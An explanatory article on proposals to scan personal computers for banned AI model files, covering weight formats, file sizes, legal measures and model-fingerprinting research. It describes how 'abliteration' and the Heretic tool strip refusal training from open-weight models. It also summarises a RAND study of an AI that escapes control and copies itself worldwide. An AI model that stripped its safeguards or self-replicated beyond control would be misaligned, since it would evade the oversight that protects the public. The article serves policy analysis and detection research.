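# Scanning Personal Computers for Banned AI Models and Deleting Them: The Privacy, Digital Rights Management and State-Overreach Objections

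## What is a model file, and why is it hard to take back?

Scanning personal computers for banned AI models is an idea for enforcing restrictions on AI that people can download. Software on a person's own machine would search for model files that a law, regulator or court forbids, and delete or disable any it found. The idea exists because many developers publish their models openly. Anyone can copy such a model onto a private computer, where it keeps working whatever the developer or a government later decides. Opponents worry about privacy, owners' control of their machines and the power scanning would give governments. Much of the argument depends on what a model is when stored on a disk, how much space it takes up and how many copies are in circulation.

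### Weights and the programs that run them

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. A separate program, far smaller and much the same from one model to the next, runs the model, so anyone who has the weights and such a program has the whole model. The program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

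An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that users can access only through the developer's own interface. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". A local model runs on the user's own computer. It needs no internet connection, and its developer cannot see what anyone asks it, as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains.

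Weights usually travel in one of two file formats. Developers tend to publish in safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a short index of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and a large model may span dozens of files. Home users more often meet GGUF, which packs the weights and a description of the model into a single file, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GGUF*. Hugging Face is the largest public host of AI models. Free programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio, GPT4All and Ollama open GGUF files much as a media player opens a film. Both formats hold only data, so a model file does nothing until other software loads it.

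In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, the programmer Willison (2026) credits the March 2023 release of llama.cpp with making it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware. Its developer's stated goal was to run a model on a MacBook using 4 bits per weight.

### How big the files are

A model file's size is very nearly the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Developers have commonly released models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can express only sixteen values, so the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of sixteen levels. The 8 billion weights then take up 32 billion bits,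 or 4 GB. Real files are a little larger because they also contain the scaling factors and usually store some layers in more bits. The rounding also slightly reduces the model's quality.

A computer has to hold the weights in working memory while the model runs, with some room to spare for the conversation. A 4 GB model leaves plenty free on a laptop with 16 GB. The same multiplication gives the other sizes:

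| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The bottom row is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, already at 4 bits each as published. The files on Hugging Face total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so most laptops could not store them, let alone load them. Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text, so about 104 billion weights, or some 52 GB, are active at a time. But the choice of experts changes from one fragment to the next, so the machine needs quick access to the full set. The hardware on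 the description page is a Dell data-centre server.

So a scan of personal computers would mostly find much smaller models. An ordinary laptop can run a model with a few billion weights, and a well-equipped desktop can run one with several tens of billions. In 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models modified to remove their safety training, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, the range that runs most readily on laptops and consumer graphics cards.

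Downloads follow a similar pattern. Models under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare a size, and models over 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Many of those small models are not chatbots. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into numbers so that search software can compare them, and it drew about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how many people run a conversational model at home. The figures do suggest that the largest open models, the ones closest to the best closed systems, are kept mainly on servers that a scan of home computers would not reach.

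### Altered copies

People usually modify the models they download. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes a model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Another method, "abliteration", takes less computing and removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity, which a modifier can locate and cancel by editing the weights. This took some knowledge of a model's inner workings until late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single typed command. 10a Labs found that people produced about 89 original models without safeguards a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month afterwards.

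The YouTuber PewDiePie's model Ajax went through several of these steps. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that he fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, used Heretic to remove its refusals, and plans to quantise the next version. At 4 bits per weight, Ajax would take up about 4.5 GB. Its name and weights differ from those of the model Alibaba published, and quantising it would change the bytes again.

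### Switching off a hosted model

A company can completely withdraw a model that stays on its own servers, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export-control letter ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It disagreed that such a narrow flaw justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, but it complied. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July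 with added safeguards, according to a timeline in the National Law Review.

Published weights have no such switch. The same article describes the leading Chinese models as downloadable and "free of an American off switch", and no other government has an off switch for them either. If Beijing had sent a comparable letter to Moonshot AI a month after Kimi K3 came out, the company could have closed its own service and taken down its page, but copies on other people's disks would have run as before. A developer also cannot close the account of someone who misuses a local model, or repair a weakness in copies already downloaded, as it could if it hosted the model itself.

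Taking a model off a public host also works poorly, because other people have often already posted repackaged copies. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed repackaged versions, about 2.4 for each original. The people who repackage models are mostly not the people who strip the safeguards, and they work from public pages without any visible coordination. Other people's accounts hosted about 1,800 repackaged versions of one producer's 192 originals. Removing the original page leaves the model available elsewhere, including on separate services such as Ollama's. One of the largest repackagers, an account called Triangle104 with 936 repackaged versions, vanished from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. This ended one source of new downloads but did not affect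 copies already on private computers.

Hosts sometimes remove models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same maker's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is working to keep his tool available in case the large platforms turn against abliterated models, according to WXXI News.

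### How many copies there are

Nobody knows how many personal computers hold a model, and download counts are a poor substitute. Hugging Face recorded 2,045 million downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to its August report (TNW, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). It counted 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, about 50% more than Hugging Face's count.

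These numbers are too high in some ways and too low in others. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so one person or one automated testing system can generate many, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out. The count also misses models that people get elsewhere, such as from Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope, or from a friend's USB stick. If even one Qwen download in a thousand ended up on a separate home computer, about two million computers would have a copy.

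Counts of models with their refusals removed vary with the search method. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, based on three tags that modifiers attach to such models. The broadest search, by the British non-profit organisation Tech Against Terrorism, found in late September more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A repository is a page of files, and many repositories offer the same model in different packaging, so the number of distinct models is smaller. The 29,000 repositories are about 1% of the nearly 3 million model repositories that theCUBE Research reports for August.

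Some people have an AI model on their computer that they did not choose to install. *Google Chrome's silent 4GB AI download problem*, published by the security company Malwarebytes in May 2026 and drawing on the work of the researcher Alexander Hanff, reported that Chrome had been downloading Gemini Nano, a small Google model, without asking or notifying the computer's owner. It did this on computers that met the model's hardware requirements. The 4 GB file is named weights.bin and sits deep inside the user's Chrome profile. When an owner deleted it, Chrome downloaded it again. Malwarebytes later added that switching off Chrome's AI features may stop this, although some users saw the file return after an update. Gemini Nano is lawful and nobody has proposed banning it. But other applications could install models in the same way, and finding a restricted model on a computer would then be weak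 evidence that its owner had put it there or knew about it.

### What a scan-and-delete scheme would do

A scan-and-delete scheme is any arrangement in which software on a person's device looks for restricted models and removes or disables them. It has four steps:

1. Somebody compiles a blocklist. This holds no models, only short codes that identify them: either a cryptographic hash, which a program computes from a file's exact bytes, or a fingerprint, some measurable trait of a model that is meant to survive alteration.
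2. Software on the device computes the same kind of code for the files it finds there and looks for a match.
3. The software may report a match to the police, a regulator or the company that supplied it. A scheme can leave this step out and keep the result on the device.
4. The software removes the model, by erasing the file, by locking it away, or by preventing other programs from loading it.

Supporters of such a scheme point to what a stripped model will do for anyone who asks. CBS News reports that an abliterated version of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 fell from 97 to about 3 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's test of whether models refuse to help terrorists, and a model of that size runs on a laptop, where no company can watch or intervene. Supporters can also cite cybercrime, weapons and sexual images of real people, though how much local models contribute to any of these harms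 is disputed. Some critics object on privacy grounds, because a program that inspects private files for models has access to everything else on the disk, and its operator could use it to search for other things. Others argue that a computer should not act against its owner on someone else's orders, as music and film companies once made computers do with digital rights management, which limits what customers can do with files they have bought. A third objection is state overreach, since a government that can add a model to the blocklist may be able to add a document. Few critics have written about model files specifically, so most of these arguments are analogies from older disputes over illegal images on phones and copy protection.

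## What has been proposed or made law?

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly proposed compulsory scanning of private computers for model files. Most measures aimed at models put duties on developers, hosts or public bodies. Britain has also passed a law against possessing one kind of model, but that part of the law has no start date yet. Only two ideas, one from a forum post and the other from a research organisation's study of emergencies, involve software that would act against a model on someone else's machine.

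| Measure | Who must act | Search of private computers | Copies already on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on Chinese AI developers, mostly proposals | Developers, hosts, business users | None | Untouched |
| Bans on government devices | Public bodies | None; agencies check their own machines | Untouched |
| Withdrawal or recall under the EU AI Act | The model's developer | None | Untouched unless the owner deletes them |
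| Orders to destroy a model | The company that trained it | None | Untouched |
| UK offence of possessing a child-abuse image generator | The person who holds the file | Only in a police investigation | The owner must delete them |
| Graphics-card certificates, a forum proposal | The chip maker | The card's software checks each model as it loads | They stay but do not run |
| Software to hunt a rogue AI, a RAND study | Whoever launches it | Yes, without consent | The software disables them |

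### Limits on release and hosting

Limits on releasing or hosting AI models reduce the supply of new copies but do not affect existing ones. Most of the American debate has been about such limits, and most of it concerns Chinese companies, which publish the most capable open-weight models.

In January 2025, shortly after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Violators would face the penalties in US export-control law, which for an individual are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Downloading a Chinese model's weights could well count as importing them, so the bill might make home users criminals. However, it does not give anyone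 the power to search their computers, and Congress has not passed it.

The executive branch has considered a different tool, the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. In 2025 the department examined whether to list several Chinese AI laboratories, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios's reporting. Listing would in effect have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. An interagency panel later approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

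The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and, on 27 July, published its weights. Developers in the United States and elsewhere could then copy, modify and redistribute the largest open-weight model so far, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, which in this case meant using the outputs of a stronger Anthropic model to train K3. Moonshot denies this and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers over distillation. Officials also considered combining regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using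 Chinese models without forbidding it.

Much of the industry opposed prohibition. In July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted a letter on X signed by two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. The signatories asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the letter with evident satisfaction in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*.

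SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes an essay published later that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which says that "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on them. He favours export controls on powerful AI chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. These measures all apply before a model's weights become public, so none would affect a copy on somebody's laptop. Both companies have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them and would gain from tighter limits on its Chinese rivals.

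Since July, Washington has mostly favored disclosure and public warnings over bans. Congress has advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which promotes American open models and requires regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would cover Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. The negotiators of a Senate draft want to go further, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

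One new restriction, on computing power, has taken effect. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires overseas data centres to identify their users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Guidance from 1 December gives some operators that already serve such companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. The rule could slow future models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule does not affect models that are already public. Officials have not restricted the Chinese developers themselves, so an American can still lawfully download Qwen or Kimi K3.

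### Bans on government devices

Governments have more freedom to restrict software on machines they own. A Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek's technology from the systems of US federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In February 2025, Australia's government directed its departments and agencies to block DeepSeek's products and remove any they found on government systems and devices. The Australian direction comes close to a scan-and-delete scheme, but the government is acting as an employer on its own devices.

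On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called for wider bans on Chinese-developed models. They want to keep all such models out of federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power or water, and forbid the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The contract rule would apply to private companies and presumably to the laptops their staff use for federal work, but not to anyone else's computers.

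In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also describe how hard such rules are to enforce. The report's first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the models with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A model file is far easier to delete than network equipment is to remove, but it is also easier to copy and harder to find.

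### Recall under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act seems to go further. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, and can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

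Under the Act, a withdrawal aims to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to return a product to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Read on its own, the phrase "disable its use" could cover deleting a file from someone's laptop.

The rest of the Act makes that reading difficult. Article 93 puts the duty on the provider, which cannot reach downloaded copies. The definition of recall also concerns products that a provider has made available to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist running a chatbot at home. Some doubt remains because that definition covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act does not separately define the recall of a model. A court might read the word more broadly for models, but the duty would still fall only on the provider.

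In practice, a recall of an open-weight model would probably mean that the provider took down its own page, asked other hosts to do the same and told users to delete their copies. Nobody would check whether they did. A provider could do more only if it had built an off switch into the program that runs the model, and users could get around that by switching programs.

### Orders to destroy a model

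Regulators and courts can also make a company destroy a model it has trained. The US Federal Trade Commission has used this remedy against companies that trained models on data they should not have had. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum required the company to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had built from pictures in its customers' photo app. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children. Copyright owners have also sought this remedy, as The New York Times did in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over models trained on its articles.

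An order of this kind binds the company in the case, which deletes its own copies and confirms that it has done so. Nobody inspects anyone else's computer. This works only for a model that its maker has not published.

### Britain's offence of possessing a model

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* puts the duty on the person who holds the file. Section 72 adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that bans making or adapting a thing to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". The definition does not mention AI, but "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a file of model weights.

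The images include indecent photographs of children, pictures that look like photographs however they were made, and certain drawings and other non-photographic images. The child shown need not be real. The images were already illegal but the models were not, as the government explains in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Offenders fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, discovered one web page with links to models that imitate 128 named victims.

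Whether a file is illegal depends on the purpose for which somebody made or adapted it. An ordinary image model is not covered merely because it could produce an illegal picture, and according to the factsheet, the offence is not aimed at AI developers. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer at BCL Solicitors, argues in an article on Mondaq that legitimate systems are hard to tell from those intended for offending because many models can produce both lawful and unlawful material. He expects the line to blur further. A scanner can measure a file's contents, but the purpose behind an alteration may only be clear from other evidence, such as the pictures somebody used to train the model or the advertisement under which they sold it.

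A person convicted in the Crown Court faces up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. Magistrates can impose shorter sentences. The Act provides several defences:

- A person charged with possession can prove that someone sent them the generator unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person charged with possessing or supplying one can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was.
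- Anyone can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
- Members of the intelligence services, and people working for the communications regulator Ofcom on online safety, have their own defences.

A separate part of the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. The person charged bears the burden of proof for each defence above. Somebody whose computer had acquired the file through another program, as many people acquired Gemini Nano through Chrome, would have a defence but need to convince a court.

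Companies that host other people's uploads commit no offence if they did not know a file was such a generator and remove it promptly once they know. This exemption encourages hosts to act on reports but does not require them to search for generators. The offence also covers UK nationals and British companies acting abroad, and directors who consent to a company's offence commit it themselves.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets no start date for section 72, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*. Some provisions took effect when the Act passed or two months later, but section 72 takes effect on a day that a minister chooses by regulations. In August 2026 the official legislation website still marked the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

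Section 72 does not give anyone the power to scan computers. Police would presumably find illegal models the way they find illegal images, by examining devices they have seized in an investigation. The same Act does let officers scan devices for child abuse images at the border. An officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller's phone or laptop holds such images can require the traveller to unlock it, and refusing without reasonable cause is an offence. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the contents with the police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of known files, and alerts the officer to any match. In trials with travellers' consent, officers examined 44 devices, and 70% yielded intelligence they could act on. The software only detects material already in the database, and the government has not proposed adding model files to it.

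Another offence in the Act, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making or supplying a tool that creates fake intimate images of people, but not possessing one. The European Union is moving closer to the British position on AI tools that produce child abuse images. In June the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to make it a crime to acquire, possess or distribute AI systems designed or adapted to produce such images, with penalties of up to two years in prison.

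### A ban that owners carry out themselves

Another part of the same Act already bans possession of certain files without using a scanner to enforce the ban. Since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess realistic pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, of sex between certain relatives, or of adults playing children under 16. The maximum sentence for possession is two years, or three for images of adults playing children. Publishing any of these images carries up to five years.

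The Ministry of Justice's guidance page *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks earlier, explained that possession is a continuing act, so anyone who already had such an image needed to delete it permanently before 6 November. The rule covers images on devices and in cloud accounts. "If you've got this material, delete it," the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones said in Wells's *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November*.

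No software checked whether people obeyed the law, but false claims spread that it provided for monitoring personal phones. These claims worried Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which relayed a Guardian report. She asked the government to explain that the law was mainly about clearing dangerous content from pornography sites. Police officers in the same report doubted that they could monitor compliance, and the head of one child-crime unit said officers should concentrate on distributors.

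If a minister brings section 72 into force, owners of illegal models could expect treatment similar to that of image owners under the image ban. Both offences allow a defence for someone who received the file unasked and did not keep it too long, and the ministry's reasoning about continuing possession would apply equally to a model. The government would therefore probably tell owners to delete the file before the start date or risk prosecution. Such a law can persuade people who worry about breaking it, but it has less effect on people who trade abuse models in secret, and the government would not know how many copies remained.

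Courts can also order a particular person to delete material. Under section 102 of the Act, a judge who sentences someone for an intimate-image offence can order them to destroy the image or take it down from the internet, and ignoring the order is itself a crime, according to the London law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). This power covers images, but a similar order for AI models would be simple to draft. It would apply only to people already convicted.

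### Software that would block or hunt models

A 2026 post on an online forum proposed that graphics cards should run only certified models. These cards do the multiplications a model needs much faster than an ordinary processor, and Nvidia makes most of the ones used for AI. Under the proposal, an official body would certify models that met a safety standard, and Nvidia's software would load a model's weights only if the model had a valid certificate. The author compared this with the certificates that let a web browser check a site's encryption.

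Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model is safe, as the author conceded. A certificate might therefore only confirm that the weights were the developer's originals, which would stop copies without the safeguards from running. This would also block harmless fine-tuned models, and the author suggested limiting the rule to the most powerful models. The author left open who would issue certificates and why Nvidia would agree to make its own products less useful.

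Unlike a blocklist, the proposed certificate check would stop everything that nobody has approved. It would delete nothing, and it need not look at a file until the owner tries to run it. But it would miss many models that people run at home, because small models run on ordinary processors and Apple's chips without Nvidia software. It would have more effect on a model as large as Kimi K3.

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, examined far more aggressive measures that governments might take against an AI that had escaped human control and copied itself to computers around the world. One option was to release software that would spread between machines, find the AI's copies and shut them down, or take over the computing power they needed. RAND also examined shutting down the global internet and setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, and found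 serious risks and practical problems with every option. The hunting software would have to enter private computers without their owners' permission, and its makers might lose control of it too. RAND was considering a last resort in a catastrophe, not a way to enforce an ordinary ban. But the software would face the same technical problem as a scan-and-delete scheme, because it would have to recognise one particular model on a machine it had never seen, even if someone had altered the file.

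## Can software recognise a banned model?

Software can recognise an exact copy of a banned model using little computing power and with almost no mistakes. Altered copies are much harder to recognise, and they make up much of what people download. Researchers have developed fingerprints that still match a model after many alterations, mostly to help companies prove that somebody has copied their model. They have tested these fingerprints on tens or hundreds of models, whereas a scan of personal computers would have to pick out a few banned models among billions of other files.

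### File names and headers

The quickest check compares a file's name, size and first few bytes, known as the header, with known model formats. A name ending in .gguf or .safetensors indicates a model. A GGUF file also begins with the letters "GGUF", so the check can still recognise it if someone renames it.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps for models using file endings, folder names, a minimum size of 8 KB and signs of machine-learning software in the app. They checked samples of 100 detected files by hand, and found that 91 of those from Chinese app stores and 97 of those from Google Play were models. The program also missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning, because those apps relied on software it did not recognise. File names alone would have been less reliable, since 24 of 100 apps inspected followed no clear naming convention,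 and the most common ending was .bin, which many other kinds of file share. A scanner can settle some of these cases by reading the file's header, as the one that Ali and Case (2026) describe in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* does for 36 model formats.

Quantising, fine-tuning or merging a model still produces a file in a recognisable format, so a format check still finds it. But the format does not show which model the file contains. A GGUF file usually includes the model's name, but anyone can edit it. The header is therefore most useful for ruling out films, games and photo libraries, so that the scanner does not have to run slower tests on them.

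### Hashes of exact copies

A scanner can identify a particular file by computing its cryptographic hash and comparing it with a blocklist. The common SHA-256 method reduces the whole file to 256 bits, all of which must be the same as in a blocklist entry to count as a match. Two different files have about one chance in 10^77 of sharing a hash, so accidental matches do not happen in practice. Sun and colleagues used an older hash, MD5, to spot the same model in different apps.

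The hash changes completely if somebody quantises the model, fine-tunes it, merges it with another or even corrects a typo in its description. Each of the 8,164 repackaged models that 10a Labs counted would need at least one entry on the list. The list's compilers could cover some copies in advance by running the popular quantisation tools themselves and adding the resulting hashes, but they could not anticipate every setting or every fine-tuned model that somebody makes at home.

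Hashing each block of weights separately would help a little. A scanner could then flag any file in which, say, half the blocks matched a banned model. This would catch copies with a new name or description, and also some fine-tuned copies, because people often retrain only part of a model and leave the rest identical. But quantisation changes nearly every block, and merging usually does too, because it averages the weights of two or more models. Partial matching could also flag a lawful model if a banned model was derived from it, since the two would share any unaltered blocks.

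### Fingerprints computed from the weights

A fingerprint can still identify a model after it has been altered, much as a perceptual hash can for a picture. The scanner calculates how similar two fingerprints are and reports a match above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated models.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compute a fingerprint without running the model at all. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains several large tables of weights, or matrices. The researchers take one matrix from each layer and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They divide each of the 128 largest values by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₂₈,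 and then calculate

f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The value of f is 128 when all 128 directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one dominates. Averaging f within each of eight groups of layers gives eight numbers, which are the whole fingerprint. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints, from 0 to 1.

In a test on 29 pairs of models, fine-tuned versions scored at least 0.97 against their originals. A 4-bit copy scored 0.93 and an 8-bit copy 0.91, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. The gap is wide, but each score compares only eight numbers per model. Two lists of eight random numbers would score above 0.9 about once in 3,000 comparisons. In real models, the eight numbers may change gradually from layer to layer, which would make chance matches more common.

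*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a method that compares the tables in which models store a row of numbers for each word fragment. Training starts from random numbers and preserves traces of them, so two models with a common ancestor have tables that line up unusually well. The method calculates how likely such an alignment would be by chance. It made no errors on LeaFBench, a public test set of related and unrelated models. Four older methods found between 37% and 99% of the related models when their thresholds were set to wrongly match 1% of the unrelated ones.

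This method can run on a modest computer because it handles only two matrices at a time. However, the scanner needs the banned model's own table to compare against. For a model with 128,000 word fragments and 4,096 numbers for each, the table takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits per number, although part of it might be enough. Sending the tables for a long list of banned models to every computer would be impractical.

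Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, carried out the most useful comparison of methods. They collected 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, and compared them with 14 originals, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
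|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights directly | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity as the model reads text | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention between paired texts | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP, the researchers' own | How much each layer changes the internal activity | 0% | 0% |

The PCS figures leave out quantised models, which that method cannot compare. Heavy retraining also weakened the two methods that look only at weights. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained on a further 500 billion word fragments. Its similarity to the original was 0.53 on PCS, only just a match, and 0.02 on ICS, far below the threshold. Quantising one model reduced its ICS similarity to 0.007. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff instead classed almost all models as related, because models that different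 companies train on similar text develop similar internal activity. A higher threshold would reduce the false matches, but REEF's scores for related and unrelated models overlapped.

TrFP avoided both kinds of error, and its fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MB even for a model with a trillion weights. The scanner has to run the model on 200 short texts to compute the fingerprint. A model merged from three others scored about 0.8 against each of them, well above the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether a merged model is banned if only one of the three original models is banned.

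Fine-tuning creates a similar difficulty. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of models using only their weights. Four measures gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similarity of 0.998 or more. This is useful to a company looking for copies of its model, but a scanner looking for a banned fine-tuned model would also flag the lawful model it came from and every other model with the same origin.

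Chen and colleagues also developed a finer measure, which compares the directions in which the matrices act. The Qwen pair scored 0.82, while another original and its chat version scored only 0.21. In a controlled test, the score of a fine-tuned Llama model fell from 0.98 to 0.89 as the researchers increased its training data from a tenth of a dataset to all of it. The measure shows roughly how much somebody has changed a model, but not what the new training taught it, which matters because Britain's offence of possessing a child-abuse image generator depends on the purpose of the training.

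Nearly all of this evidence also concerns models that produce text. Methods designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Image generators are another kind of model, so the British case would need its own tests.

### Fingerprints computed from answers

A scanner can also prompt a running model and compare its outputs with those of a banned one. This is the only option when the scanner cannot read the weights, such as when a company hosts the model or an application keeps it encrypted on the disk.

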